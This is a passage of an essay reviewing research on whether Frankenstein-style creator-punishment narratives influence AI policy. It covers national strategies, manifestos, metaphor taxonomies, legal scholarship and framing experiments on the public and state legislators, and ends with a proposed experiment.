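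They found that the strategies typically attach values such as fairness to AI, make it seem familiar or a matter of national pride, and then alternate fear with hope to create urgency. Within a few lines, the Belgian strategy promises that AI "can set us free" and then warns that Belgium might fall behind. The two main fears in these documents are falling behind and AI harming people, for example by putting many of them out of work or by favouring men for technical jobs. The second fear is closer to the old stories, but the people harmed are workers and job applicants rather than the makers of the software.

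The Czech strategy notes that the Czech writer Karel Čapek coined the word "robot" in 1920. It mentions him as a source of national pride, although the robots in the play he coined it for kill nearly everybody.

Bucher and colleagues also checked their reading by running the strategies through VADER, a program that scores how positive or negative a sentence is from its words, and used a second word list to measure intensity. Most sentences were neutral or positive, with a smaller share of negative ones in most documents. The Austrian and Icelandic strategies had more negative sentences than most. These results support the finding that fear and hope occur close together, but they can't show what the fear is about. A warning that machines will take Icelanders' jobs could get the same score as a warning that Iceland's best engineers will emigrate, and the Icelandic strategy did warn about people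 with specialised education leaving.

The interviews provide rare evidence of how people who draft AI policy view popular fears. One adviser complained that "hysteria" about AI, especially in the media, had become unbearable. Another recalled that one country's president had imposed the rhetoric about the fear of missing the fourth industrial revolution. These remarks suggest that at least some drafters saw the fear of machines as something to calm and the fear of missing out as something to use. Nathalie Nevejans had taken a similar view of the golem when she advised the European Parliament. Two remarks are thin evidence, though, and Bucher and colleagues used the interviews only as background. They also do not claim that the strategies changed what anyone did.

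In these studies, the race between countries is the best documented rival to the creator-punishment narrative. Bareis and Katzenbach found international competition in the strategies of all four countries they studied, and Bucher and colleagues found the fear of falling behind in a wide range of European strategies, including those of Belgium, Czechia, Finland and Spain. Neither team counted how many passages described a race, so the percentage is unknown. But the race narrative clearly implies that governments should hurry, and a government that believes it is losing will be reluctant to make its own companies stop.

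### Manifestos and consultations

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, come closer to the old plot because they chose texts about risk. They compared three manifestos, one from each of three camps:

- *The Problem* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superhuman AI to wipe out humanity unless governments intervene;
- Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023);
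- the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), from 2022, which is concerned with harm to marginalised communities.

They asked the same questions of each text: what future it presents as desirable, who gains and loses, what science is for, and how much people can still change.

MIRI's manifesto contains nearly the whole creator-punishment plot. AI laboratories fail to take the danger seriously and build something with goals of its own, which destroys them along with everyone else. The proposed remedy is a capability pause, with a global "off switch" and an international agreement to halt or severely restrict AI development. Oldenburg and Papyshev report no myth in this text, but they do find Frankenstein in Andreessen's manifesto, where he uses the reference to make critics of technology look old-fashioned. A search for the name would therefore find the manifesto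 that rejects the plot and miss the one that depends on it.

DAIR's text supports a different kind of restraint, in which people may refuse to build a harmful system even when it is technically possible. The argument is based on justice and the wishes of the communities affected, and it doesn't depend on hubris, an apocalypse or a prediction that the system will turn on its makers.

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three camps treat the future as fixed unless everybody adopts their remedy, and that this narrows what governments consider. They see the same habit in the policies of the EU, Britain, the United States, Brazil, Russia and China. For example, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI applied to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They read this as a belief that more computing means more danger. They may be right, but officials also need a rule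 they can check, and computing power is easier to measure than danger.

Finding the same assumption in a manifesto and a law doesn't show that it travelled from one to the other. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, whether through lobbying, the media or some other route, and suggest interviewing the people involved. Three hand-picked manifestos also can't show how common a story is.

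A study they summarise used more promising texts. In 2023 Onur Bakiner analysed 302 responses to the draft of the EU's AI Act and found that different groups had conflicting ideas of what AI is and how far the law can direct it. People who respond to a draft law usually say what they want changed, so a researcher could compare their stories with their demands. However, Bakiner studied visions of AI in general rather than stories in which makers are punished.

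In *AI policymaking as drama*, Powell and McKelvey reflect on their own part in AI consultations in Britain and Canada. Their subtitle mentions stages, roles and ghosts, and the drama is the consultation itself, in which experts like them play a part and may wonder whether it makes any difference. They noticed that talk of inevitability and hype dominated the proceedings, which agrees with what Bareis and Katzenbach found in policy documents. Taking part let them see things that a reader of documents would miss, but they didn't code a set of texts, so their article can't be used to estimate how often anyone mentioned a monster.

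### Where a runaway creation fits among the metaphors

Scholars of political language have long had trouble combining each other's results. One finds a "conflict" metaphor, another a "war" metaphor and a third a "battle" metaphor, and all three may mean the same thing. *Narrative Frames* (Stone, 2026) proposes a standard list of 49 frames to solve this problem.

Stone began with 685 entries in MetaNet, a database of common metaphors such as "argument is war". He split each entry at the word "is" and grouped the second halves by theme, so that "war", "battlefield" and "invading a territory" all went under WAR. He then checked his list against the categories in 82 studies of metaphor in political language, published between 1980 and 2023, and added subdivisions where needed. The final list has 22 main frames and 27 subdivisions, such as JOURNEY/RACE and JOURNEY/QUEST.

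Stone's list has no frame for a maker who loses control. The nearest is MYTHICAL, which is subdivided into CLASSICAL, JUDEOCHRISTIAN and SPIRITUAL, but Stone explains only WAR and JOURNEY in any detail, so coders have to guess the boundaries of the others. A larger problem is that the list sorts images, while a creator-punishment narrative is a plot, so coders could put versions of the same plot in half a dozen different frames.

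| Image | Likely frame |
|---|---|
| AI as Promethean fire | MYTHICAL/CLASSICAL |
| Elon Musk's "summoning the demon" | MYTHICAL/JUDEOCHRISTIAN |
| A monster on the loose | ANIMAL/BEAST or MYTHICAL |
| A broom that keeps fetching water | POWER AND HIERARCHY/SLAVERY or MYTHICAL |
| A maker who abandons his child | RELATIONSHIPS/FAMILY |

Stone's list would also put Macron's admiring reference to Prometheus and Boris Johnson's mocking one in the same category, MYTHICAL/CLASSICAL, presumably along with a minister's remark that chips are the industry's Achilles heel. The race metaphor has its own entry with a full description, including a warning that it may encourage rushed decisions. A team using the list could therefore count race metaphors fairly easily, but would have to invent a method for counting references to Frankenstein.

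Nobody yet knows whether two people using the list would agree. Stone grouped the metaphors by hand, and some choices were difficult, such as whether "the path of a boat" is about a journey or a vehicle. He recommends that future researchers test agreement between coders. They may first have to find the data, because the paper's reference for the 685 metaphors is to a photonics project also called MetaNet. Stone hasn't yet applied the list to a body of writing about AI, so it can't show how common any frame is there.

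Matthijs Maas's review *AI is Like…*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, lists 55 analogies that people have used for AI and suggests what each one brings to a policymaker's attention. Describing AI as a product, for example, brings product-safety rules to mind. The term "foundation model", for a model on which other firms build, raises the question of whether the original developer is liable for those firms' mistakes.

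Parts of the Frankenstein and golem stories appear in other entries, though neither story has its own. One entry describes AI as a supernatural being, such as a god or a demon, with an emphasis on a force beyond human control. Another describes AI as "our creation", which suggests that people have something like a parent's duties towards it. A third presents AI as a possible cause of global catastrophe and raises the question of whether to pause or halt progress.

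The second and third of these entries nearly repeat the old dispute about what Victor did wrong. In Maas's scheme, thinking of AI as a creation leads to duties of care, and thinking of it as a catastrophe leads to a possible pause. But the maker owes those duties of care to the AI, as Victor owed them to his creature. A liability law covers what the maker owes everyone else, and thinking of AI as a creation doesn't by itself lead a legislator to such a law.

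The Institute for Law & AI review explains more persuasively how a metaphor can affect law. Judges often decide new cases by comparing them with old ones, so the choice of comparison can decide who wins. In the mid-2000s, American courts dealing with censorship by search engines tended to compare the engines with newspaper editorials. Chatbots now raise a similar question. A chatbot's maker may have some of the protection that Section 230 gives websites if the chatbot resembles a search engine, but may have none if it resembles an author.

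*Frankenstein* can't easily influence the law in this way, because courts have no body of rules about monsters that might apply to a chatbot. A lawyer could call a product a Frankenstein's monster, but would still have to argue that it was defective. The old stories would have to influence the law earlier, by persuading legislators to take up a subject or see it in a certain way. Maas thinks metaphors do this too, but he cautions that stressing the terrible injuries weapons cause, which had some success in the campaigns against blinding lasers and landmines, has reportedly done less for the campaign against "killer robots".

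His list of implications is a scholar's judgment about where each comparison tends to lead. He didn't count how often people use the 55 analogies or trace any of them to a statute.

### Are narratives the drivers of AI law?

The legal scholar Claire Boine makes the boldest claim in this literature. In her 2026 essay *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, she calls stories "central drivers" of AI law and policy across borders. She writes that the myth of artificial life, whether as the golem, Frankenstein or HAL 9000 (the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*), has long shaped how societies think about intelligent machines.

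Boine mentions the golem and Frankenstein only in that sentence and uses two other cases as evidence. The first begins in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie, and two months later China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The investor Kai-Fu Lee called the matches China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that had shocked the United States in 1957. American writers and officials then began to describe a new cold war over AI. In Boine's account, this made export controls and subsidies for chip factories seem natural and cooperation with China seem naive.

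The language certainly spread. A national commission that reported to Congress in 2021 wrote that the Go match had "shocked other nations into action" but not the United States. It is harder to show that the story caused the policies. Boine herself mentions that many countries were publishing AI strategies in 2017, that Canada's came out before China's, and that the Chinese plan mentioned neither the United States nor the Cold War. Two months would also be very little time to write a comprehensive national plan, although officials could have started after the first match. As for the American subsidies, defence officials would have had reason to worry even without the Sputnik comparison, because most advanced chips came from a single company in Taiwan, about 110 miles from the Chinese mainland.

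Boine's second case, the EU's AI Act, is stronger because she can match features of the law to particular beliefs. The officials who began work on it had been reading about scandals. Amazon had built a recruiting tool that marked down women's CVs, and the Dutch tax authority, using an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. The resulting law has special rules for AI in hiring, credit, policing and migration, and Boine remarks that the uses it classes as high-risk look like a list of those headlines.

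When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the draft had no suitable category for it. According to Boine, the experts policymakers hurriedly consulted belonged to the AI safety community, and many believed that AI systems become more capable, and so more dangerous, as the computing power used to train them increases. The law now presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of such a model must assess its risks, test it against attack, secure it and report serious incidents.

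Boine's study comes as close as any of these to connecting the fear of losing control with a legal duty. The people who proposed the threshold worried that machines might escape human control, and similar worries have led MIRI to call for a halt. In Brussels the result was a set of duties for developers. But those duties were based on a technical idea about computing power, and Boine doesn't suggest that anybody reached it through *Frankenstein*.

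Boine also shows that legislators missed the risk from companion chatbots, which are designed to feel like a friend. Such a chatbot may need far less computing power than the law's threshold and may also fall outside its high-risk list. Boine cites a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after forming a romantic attachment to a persona on Character.AI, a companion chatbot service. The danger came from a design that encouraged attachment, and stories about biased algorithms and ever larger models had not prepared legislators to see it.

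The essay's main weakness is that Boine defines stories too broadly, counting scientific theories and experts' mental models along with metaphors and historical comparisons. On that definition, it would be very difficult to write a law that no story had shaped, since legislators always have some belief about what they are regulating. Her claim may well be true in this broad sense, but that doesn't support the narrower claim that stories about punished creators have changed AI law.

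### Frankenstein as a category of news

The communication scholar Matthew Nisbet listed frames that recur when journalists and campaigners argue about science. They include social progress, economic competitiveness, morality, scientific uncertainty, public accountability, conflict between rival camps, and runaway technology, which he also calls Pandora's box or Frankenstein's monster. He built on work from 1989 in which William Gamson and Andre Modigliani found a "runaway" interpretation in American coverage of nuclear power, the idea that people had started something they didn't understand and could no longer get out of.

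Nisbet's definition of the frame covers news stories that call for precaution because a technology might have catastrophic, uncontrollable effects, and stories that treat those effects as unavoidable. A coder would therefore give the same code to an article that demanded a halt to AI research and one that said it was too late for a halt, although only the first favours any action.

The frame also leaves out much of what people use *Frankenstein* to say. Dov Greenbaum and Mark Gerstein wrote in the Los Angeles Times that makers mustn't walk away from their creations, and called for tests, error reports and a regulator. A coder using Nisbet's list would probably put most of their article under public accountability, even though a film of *Frankenstein* inspired it. Senator Gallego's monster on the loose would count as runaway technology. A percentage for this frame therefore doesn't measure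 how common creator-punishment narratives are, and it probably misses many that favour developer responsibility.

Rare categories also create a problem of arithmetic. Suppose two coders read 100 articles about AI, each finds the runaway frame in five of them, and they pick the same article only twice. They agree that two articles have the frame and that 92 don't, so they can report 94 percent agreement. But if each had marked five articles at random, they would have agreed on about 90.5 percent anyway. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

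(0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.37

Researchers usually want agreement between coders, corrected for chance, to be at least about 0.7. Although the coders in this invented example gave the same answer 94 percent of the time, they don't really agree about what a runaway-technology story is. Anyone who reads that a certain share of AI coverage used the Frankenstein frame should look for the corrected figure for that frame, because an average over all the categories can hide poor agreement on one of them.

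For a 2017 paper, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz paid online workers to label passages about AI published in the New York Times from 1986 to 2016. The coverage was consistently more optimistic than pessimistic, but worry about losing control of AI grew in the later years. Bareis and Katzenbach summarise other studies from the same period, which found that AI reporting mostly showed off new products and featured business people far more often than anyone else. These studies predate ChatGPT, and their findings may not describe the news in September 2026, when AI companies were warning about their own models.

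The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published a broader report on AI narratives in 2018, written with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. It draws on a series of workshops and covers fiction as well as news. The report found that popular stories in the English-speaking West tend to give AI a human shape and to swing between utopia and disaster. Its contributors worried that such stories could distort public debate and, through it, research and regulation. They know the stories well and their worry is reasonable, but the report is a synthesis of expert opinion. They didn't measure how often the stories occur in policy debates or check whether they influenced any decision.

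Journalists and novelists may also portray AI differently from how the public imagines it. For *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of Americans for a metaphor for AI. They collected more than 12,000 answers over 12 months and sorted them into 20 dominant metaphors. People generally saw AI as warm and competent, and their perceptions of it became warmer and more humanlike over the year. Their metaphors also helped predict whether they trusted AI and were willing to use it.

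These results don't suggest that people are preoccupied with monsters, but they don't rule out an influence from the old stories. A person can find a chatbot friendly, as Victor's creature was at first, and still fear what its successors might do. The method was also unlikely to detect a story about a maker's mistake and its punishment, because a single metaphor such as "a tool" or "a thief" can't convey a plot.

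### Why nobody has tested the link

None of these studies tests whether Frankenstein, Prometheus, the golem or the sorcerer's apprentice led a government to choose one AI policy over another, and most were not designed to. Bucher and colleagues, like Oldenburg and Papyshev, explicitly decline to explain how a text affects a decision. Boine does make a causal claim, but about other stories.

This is partly because the names are rare. Between them, the researchers who read the strategies and manifestos mention one reference to Prometheus, one to Čapek and one dismissive reference to Frankenstein. The documents may contain more, since nobody was compiling a list, but so few cases would allow very little statistical analysis. A search for names would also miss passages like the warning that members cut from the European Parliament's robotics resolution. Searching for the plot instead would find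 more cases, but coders would disagree much more often.

How often a story appears is a poor guide to its influence. A story repeated in a thousand opinion pieces may have no effect on a committee that has already decided what it wants. An adviser may strongly influence a minister by telling a story that leaves no written record. Policy can also affect how often a story appears. If a government announces a strict AI law and journalists respond by writing about Frankenstein, a researcher who compares the dates carelessly might conclude that the articles caused the law.

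A better test would start with texts written to change a particular law, such as the 302 responses to the draft AI Act. Two coders would separately answer the five questions about creator, fault, victim, remedy and endorsement for each text. They could then check whether, among writers with similar interests, those who tell a creator-punishment narrative ask for different remedies from those who don't, and whether those remedies appear in the next draft of the law. The writers need similar interests because a trade association and a campaign group would want different things anyway.

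If the remedies did appear, the researcher would still have to interview the drafters, who might remember being influenced by the story or only by a lobbyist. Experiments can isolate a frame's effect on readers' opinions more cleanly, but those readers aren't usually negotiating a law.

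## Experiments on the public and on legislators

If people who read alarming articles about AI worry about it more than other people do, they may have picked the articles because they were already worried. A similar problem arises in the national panel survey of Americans that Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues report in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*. People who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI both as social progress and as a Pandora's box. The news may have led them to both descriptions, or people with a lot to say about technology may read more about it.

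In an experiment, chance decides who reads what. If a researcher flips a coin for each of 2,000 people to decide which of two texts they read, the two groups will be about equally anxious, educated and fond of *Terminator* films beforehand. Any later difference in their opinions comes from the texts or from luck, and the researcher can use statistics to estimate how large a difference luck alone is likely to produce. A study of speeches can't isolate the effect of mentioning Frankenstein in this way, because senators choose whether to mention it, probably for reasons that also affect their votes.

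Experiments have the drawback of being artificial. In most of those on AI, paid participants read a short text and answer a few questions straight afterwards.

### One sentence about the end of humanity

The most direct test of the runaway-technology frame dates from March 2020. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults, all of whom read the same short definition of AI. Chance then decided which of four texts came with it:

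- nothing more;
- a social-progress sentence, which said that according to some people AI can "make people safer, improve lives, and solve many of the world's problems";
- a Pandora's box sentence, which said that according to some people it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity";
- both sentences.

The experiment also randomly assigned people to see no pictures, the Siri logo and an Amazon Echo, two friendly household robots, or two murderous movie AIs, Skynet and Ultron. Combining the four texts with the four picture conditions produced 16 groups.

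Participants then rated their support for developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and "banning artificial intelligence altogether". Bingaman and colleagues reversed the answers about a ban and averaged the three into a score from 0 to 4, where 4 is the most favourable to AI. The average was 2.59 after the progress sentence, 2.55 after both sentences, 2.50 after neither and 2.41 after Pandora's box. Only the gap between progress and Pandora's box was statistically significant, so there was no statistically significant difference between reading the Pandora's box sentence and reading neither. Based on the size of the two groups and the spread of their scores, the true gap between progress and Pandora's box is probably between 0.07 and 0.29 points.

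The pictures made no clear difference by themselves, but they did in combination with the text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw Siri and the Echo with the progress sentence, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw Skynet and Ultron with Pandora's box. That gap of about half a point is probably an overestimate, because it compares the highest and lowest of 16 fairly small groups, whose positions are partly due to luck. The result is still interesting because Skynet and Ultron both turn on the people who built them, so for anyone who remembered the films, those pictures were the nearest thing in the experiment to a story about creators being punished.

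### From an effect size to a share of the public

Researchers usually report a gap like this in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary, so that they can compare studies that use different scales. Bingaman and colleagues put the gap between progress and Pandora's box at 0.17 standard deviations, though their rounded averages give a figure closer to 0.2.

Replacing the progress sentence with Pandora's box lowers support for public funding of AI research by 0.17 standard deviations. If opinions follow a bell curve and half of the people who read the progress sentence support funding, about 43 percent of those who read about Pandora's box would support it. Allowing for chance, the share could be anywhere from 38 to 48 percent.

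A seven-point shift would decide many referendums, but there are two reasons not to expect one. First, seven points is the difference between two opposite messages. Compared with no message, the Pandora's box message would cut support from 50 to about 46 percent, and that smaller change could easily be due to chance. Second, the same shift changes support by fewer points when opinion is lopsided. If 90 percent of people initially supported a policy, a shift of 0.17 would leave about 87 percent.

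The public has also changed since March 2020, when nobody outside a few laboratories had talked to anything like ChatGPT. In October 2025 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults and found that 48.6 percent considered AI very or extremely risky for society. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) compares Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. Respondents viewed AI scientists most negatively, mainly because they thought the scientists' work was causing unintended consequences, which is most of what Victor Frankenstein is accused of. One more sentence about danger may have less effect on people who already believe this than it had on people in 2020, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment.

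### Metaphors and blame

A metaphor might change what people want done about a problem without changing how worried they are. Stone (2024), in *International AI Narratives Research*, describes a Stanford experiment in which about 500 people read crime reports with identical statistics. Some reports described crime as a beast preying on a town, and others described it as a virus. Readers of the beast version leaned towards more police and prisons, while readers of the virus version leaned towards social reforms, such as education and reducing economic inequality. If *Frankenstein* influences AI policy, it presumably does so in the same way, by making one remedy seem to follow naturally from the story.

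Stone's own work on AI analyses about 300,000 words of text from politicians, companies, campaigners and the public in the EU, Britain and the United States. He argues that campaigners who describe AI as a war accidentally push the public towards the industry's favourite metaphor, the race, because people look for an enemy and settle on a foreign country. He may be right, but to test this causal claim he would need to assign the metaphors to people at random.

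The largest set of experiments on AI metaphors is in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) by the FrameWorks Institute, an American think tank that advises charities and campaigners on communication. The institute surveyed 7,867 adults in three waves between July 2022 and March 2023. Most read a short message about AI and bias before answering questions, while a control group read none. A message comparing AI to an echo of society's prejudices made little difference, but a version adding that AI echoes the interests of powerful people raised agreement, by 6.5 percent compared with the control group, that biased generative AI causes harm. A message saying that AI amplifies bias lowered the belief that AI is unbiased by about 4 percent. Each wave tested up to 14 messages on several outcomes, so a few of the statistically significant results are probably due to chance.

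These changes in how people understand AI don't show which laws they want. The surveys also asked about laws. In the second wave, the FrameWorks Institute asked whether citizens should be able to sue companies whose AI products cause harm. In the first wave, and apparently the second, it asked about halting existing companies' use and development of AI until an independent assessment was complete and they had dealt with every concern. The institute may therefore already have data on whether a message can raise support for liability without raising support for a conditional pause, or the reverse. Its published results don't include effects on either question, and it averaged each question with others on related subjects.

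The institute also advises campaigners to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and isn't conscious, because in focus groups and interviews this definition moved people away from the idea that AI would take over and towards thinking about what human beings do with it. The institute wants the public to hold AI companies accountable, so it regards the image of a runaway creature as a distraction.

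Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI as though it were alive changes readers' opinions. Between January and May 2026 they gave 718 Americans several pages about chatbots or recommendation systems. For example, half read that nobody understands how the models "think", and half read about the "mechanisms" behind them. The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions about who is responsible for harm, whether people might lose control of AI, or almost anything else.

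A further 97 people read three frightening articles, one of which compared AI to nuclear weapons, and came to see AI's effect on society as more negative. Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of about 147,000, meaning the data were that many times as likely if the reading had changed opinions as if it hadn't. This measures how strong the evidence is that opinions changed, but not how much they changed. Readers also lost some confidence in safety testing, but the questions about testing were different before and after the reading, which may account for part of that change.

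The frightening articles did not noticeably change whom people blamed. Before and after reading, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for an accident, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours. The data were about three times as likely if the developer's rank had not changed as if it had, which is modest evidence of no effect. This is the most relevant result so far on whether fear of AI leads people to hold its makers responsible. The result is limited because participants may not have connected articles about the end of the world with accidents such as wrong opening hours.

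A monster story might help the maker if readers blame the monster instead. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), 122 students at the University of South Carolina read about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose bad medical advice had killed someone. One version said the program "made an error when it recommended" the cure, and the other described the program as a tool. In the researchers' statistical model, which adjusted for students' experience with AI, students who read the first version held the company less responsible. But the raw averages differed slightly in the opposite direction, with the company's responsibility rated 72 out of 100 in the first version and 69 in the second. Averages summarize these answers poorly because the answers clustered at 50 and 100, but an effect that appears only in the model, in a sample this small,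 needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

How researchers ask about blame may affect the results more than the wording of the story does. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* summarises a study by Joo in which people who had to divide the blame for a misdeed gave the company a smaller share when the AI seemed human. When people rated each party separately, they blamed the company just as much whether or not the AI seemed human. Courts can hold several parties fully liable for the same injury, so separate ratings are probably the better guide to what people want from a liability law.

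### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Some critics of AI companies believe that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each group of participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, on one subject, which was AI as a catastrophic threat, present problems such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read no headlines.

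The catastrophe headlines made catastrophe seem more plausible. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third study, the rise was 0.31, which was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 effects were zero, about three would still look significant at the usual 5 percent threshold.

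The studies found no clear evidence that the catastrophe headlines distracted people from present harms. In the first study, ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms rose by 0.18 points on the five-point scale. The best evidence for distraction came from the second study, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction. In the third and largest study, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been due to chance. In every group, people considered AI more likely to cause present harms than to cause a catastrophe.

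Hoes and Gilardi's results are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias, but they are weaker evidence about legislatures. A survey respondent can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to choose between them. The critics' complaint is partly about this competition for legislators' time.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) also concluded that people respond more to nearby harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They wrote in November 2025 that campaigns about extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation. Less than a year later, senators and candidates hurried to respond to Jacob Coxon's warning. Extinction can evidently get politicians' attention when a former insider raises it at the right time, but this episode doesn't show whether it can hold the public's attention.

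### An email to every state legislator

In late 2021 two political scientists, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, ran an experiment on all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the US. They worked with a nonpartisan think tank on AI, which gave them a real reason to write to legislators (Schiff and Schiff 2024, *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*). Each legislator received one of six randomly chosen emails with an invitation to an online seminar in December.

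Some emails contained a story. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a faulty facial-recognition match, and another was about competition between the United States and China. Other emails offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank and linked to its website. The two researchers also varied whether the emails were about economics and geopolitics or about ethics and society. They recorded who clicked on the story or fact sheet, who clicked to register for the seminar, and who attended.

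Legislators who received a story were 30 percent more likely to engage than those who received the control email. This is a relative increase, so its practical size depends on how many legislators engaged with the control email. If 10 percent did, a story would raise engagement to 13 percent, but if 2 percent did, it would raise engagement to only 2.6 percent. Schiff and Schiff's summary gives neither that rate nor a margin of error.

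Emails containing stories engaged legislators about as much as emails containing expert information. This surprised the researchers, because people in AI policy put so much faith in expertise, but it also means that stories had no advantage. Both kinds of email drew more engagement than a note about a think tank, perhaps because both gave legislators something to read. Legislators in both parties were as interested in ethical subjects as in economic ones. Engagement was much higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and in states that hadn't yet passed a law on AI.

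A click on a link shows that the person reading the inbox, who may be an assistant, thought the message was worth a few seconds, but it doesn't show which side the legislator is on. A member who strongly supports facial recognition might open the story about Williams to prepare a reply. Even a legislator persuaded by the story would have to get a bill past committee chairs, lobbyists and party leaders who never saw the email.

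The click still matters a little, because a legislature can't act on a problem none of its members has noticed. Attending the seminar is better evidence of interest, since it takes up part of a working day.

Experiments on other subjects show that the effects of stories can be hard to predict. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five trials, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails, in which researchers sent legislators fact sheets about substance use. More legislators clicked when the sender told a story about his or her own experience or motives, but fewer opened the email, replied or clicked when the story was about somebody else. *Frankenstein* is also about somebody else, but so was the story of Robert Williams. The effect therefore probably depends on the subject or the sender.

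Some researchers have measured more than clicks. *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails* (2022) reports a trial about childhood adversity in which researchers also counted requests for a consultation and mentions of child maltreatment in legislators' social media posts. Daniel Schiff later worked on *How new issues become polarized*, a study that came closer to actual votes. It combines a survey of 129 state legislators with case studies of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Neither the survey nor the case studies can isolate the effect of a story as the emails did.

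A story that changed public opinion would affect legislation only if politicians followed the public. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Daniel Schiff compared the timing of what the public and federal policymakers said about AI. Public attention to AI in general tended to precede policymakers' attention. On the ethics of AI, he found such influence only when the public was talking about economics. Timing is weaker evidence of influence than a randomized experiment, because one event can prompt both groups to speak, with the public responding sooner. But the results suggest that public alarm might get AI onto the political agenda without determining what politicians do about it.

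### How well the experiments fit the question

None of these researchers set out to test a story in which a maker suffers for what he made. The Pandora's box sentence contains a frightening outcome but no maker. The institute's messages sometimes blame companies, but the victims are Black, brown and low-income communities, while the companies prosper. The two stories Schiff and Schiff mention, race and wrongful arrest, also have different plots.

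| Experiment | What people read | Question closest to liability | Question closest to a pause | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bingaman and colleagues | One or two sentences, with or without pictures | None | A total ban, averaged with two other questions | Straight after |
| FrameWorks Institute | Short messages, mostly about bias | Letting citizens sue; no effect published | Halting AI until an assessment; no effect published | Straight after |
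| Hou and colleagues | Several pages of articles | Ranking of who is responsible | None | Same session |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines and opening lines | None in the main results | None in the main results | Same survey |
| Schiff and Schiff | An email | None | None | Up to the December seminar |

Total bans and legal liability are also very different policies. Someone who opposes "banning artificial intelligence altogether" may still want to stop companies from training models more powerful than today's, and might also want them to pay for accidents. An average of three answers about supporting AI can't distinguish these opinions.

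The experiments provide very little evidence about how long effects last. Bingaman and colleagues recommended that others study this and the effects of repeated exposure to the same frame. The effect of a single sentence could fade within hours. Or an effect too small to detect after one reading could build up over years of headlines and films, in which case one-off experiments would underestimate it.

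Evidence from climate politics suggests that fiction can influence people more than a sentence of information. Page, Ruebeck and Walsh (2023), in *The narrative of policy change*, ran an online experiment with about 6,000 people. Participants' belief that the government responds to citizens rose by 0.07 standard deviations after they learned about the Inflation Reduction Act, a large American climate law, and by 0.5 after they watched a short fictional story about activists that served as a loose backstory to the law. The story also increased donations to lobbying organisations by 19 percent. It was hopeful, so a tragedy such as *Frankenstein* may not work as well, but the experiment shows that researchers can use a story as a treatment and measure behaviour afterwards.

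### Two versions of *Frankenstein*

A direct test would compare two versions of a two-page retelling, one for each reading of the novel. In one, Victor's fault is making the creature at all. In the other, making it was reasonable and his fault is running away. Both versions would keep the same creature, the same deaths, the same end for Victor and the same closing line comparing him with today's AI companies. Neither would mention a law, because a text that recommended a pause would measure whether readers take advice, not whether they draw a conclusion from a story.

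Two more groups are necessary. One would read a story with the same creature and the same deaths but no maker, to separate the effect of a guilty maker from the effect of fear. The other would read an ordinary article about AI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gave AI experts one of four texts to read, including a baseline of this kind, a WIRED article that avoids existential risk. Another text was by Bill Joy, who recommended that researchers give up some fields. Nathalie Nevejans had considered that recommendation in her work for the European Parliament.

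Every participant would then rate two proposals separately, in random order. One would make AI companies pay for harm their systems cause, even if the companies had been careful. The other would ban the training of any system more capable than today's for five years. Each proposal should state a drawback, such as higher prices or later medical discoveries, because otherwise people may approve of anything that sounds safe. Another option is a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages of rules whose features vary at random. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a December 2025 experiment of this kind on AI regulation in seven countries, and a researcher could add the two retellings to a similar design.

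Suppose the results were as follows.

| Version | Support the pause | Support liability |
|---|---|---|
| Victor should not have made the creature | 46% | 70% |
| Victor should not have abandoned it | 40% | 75% |

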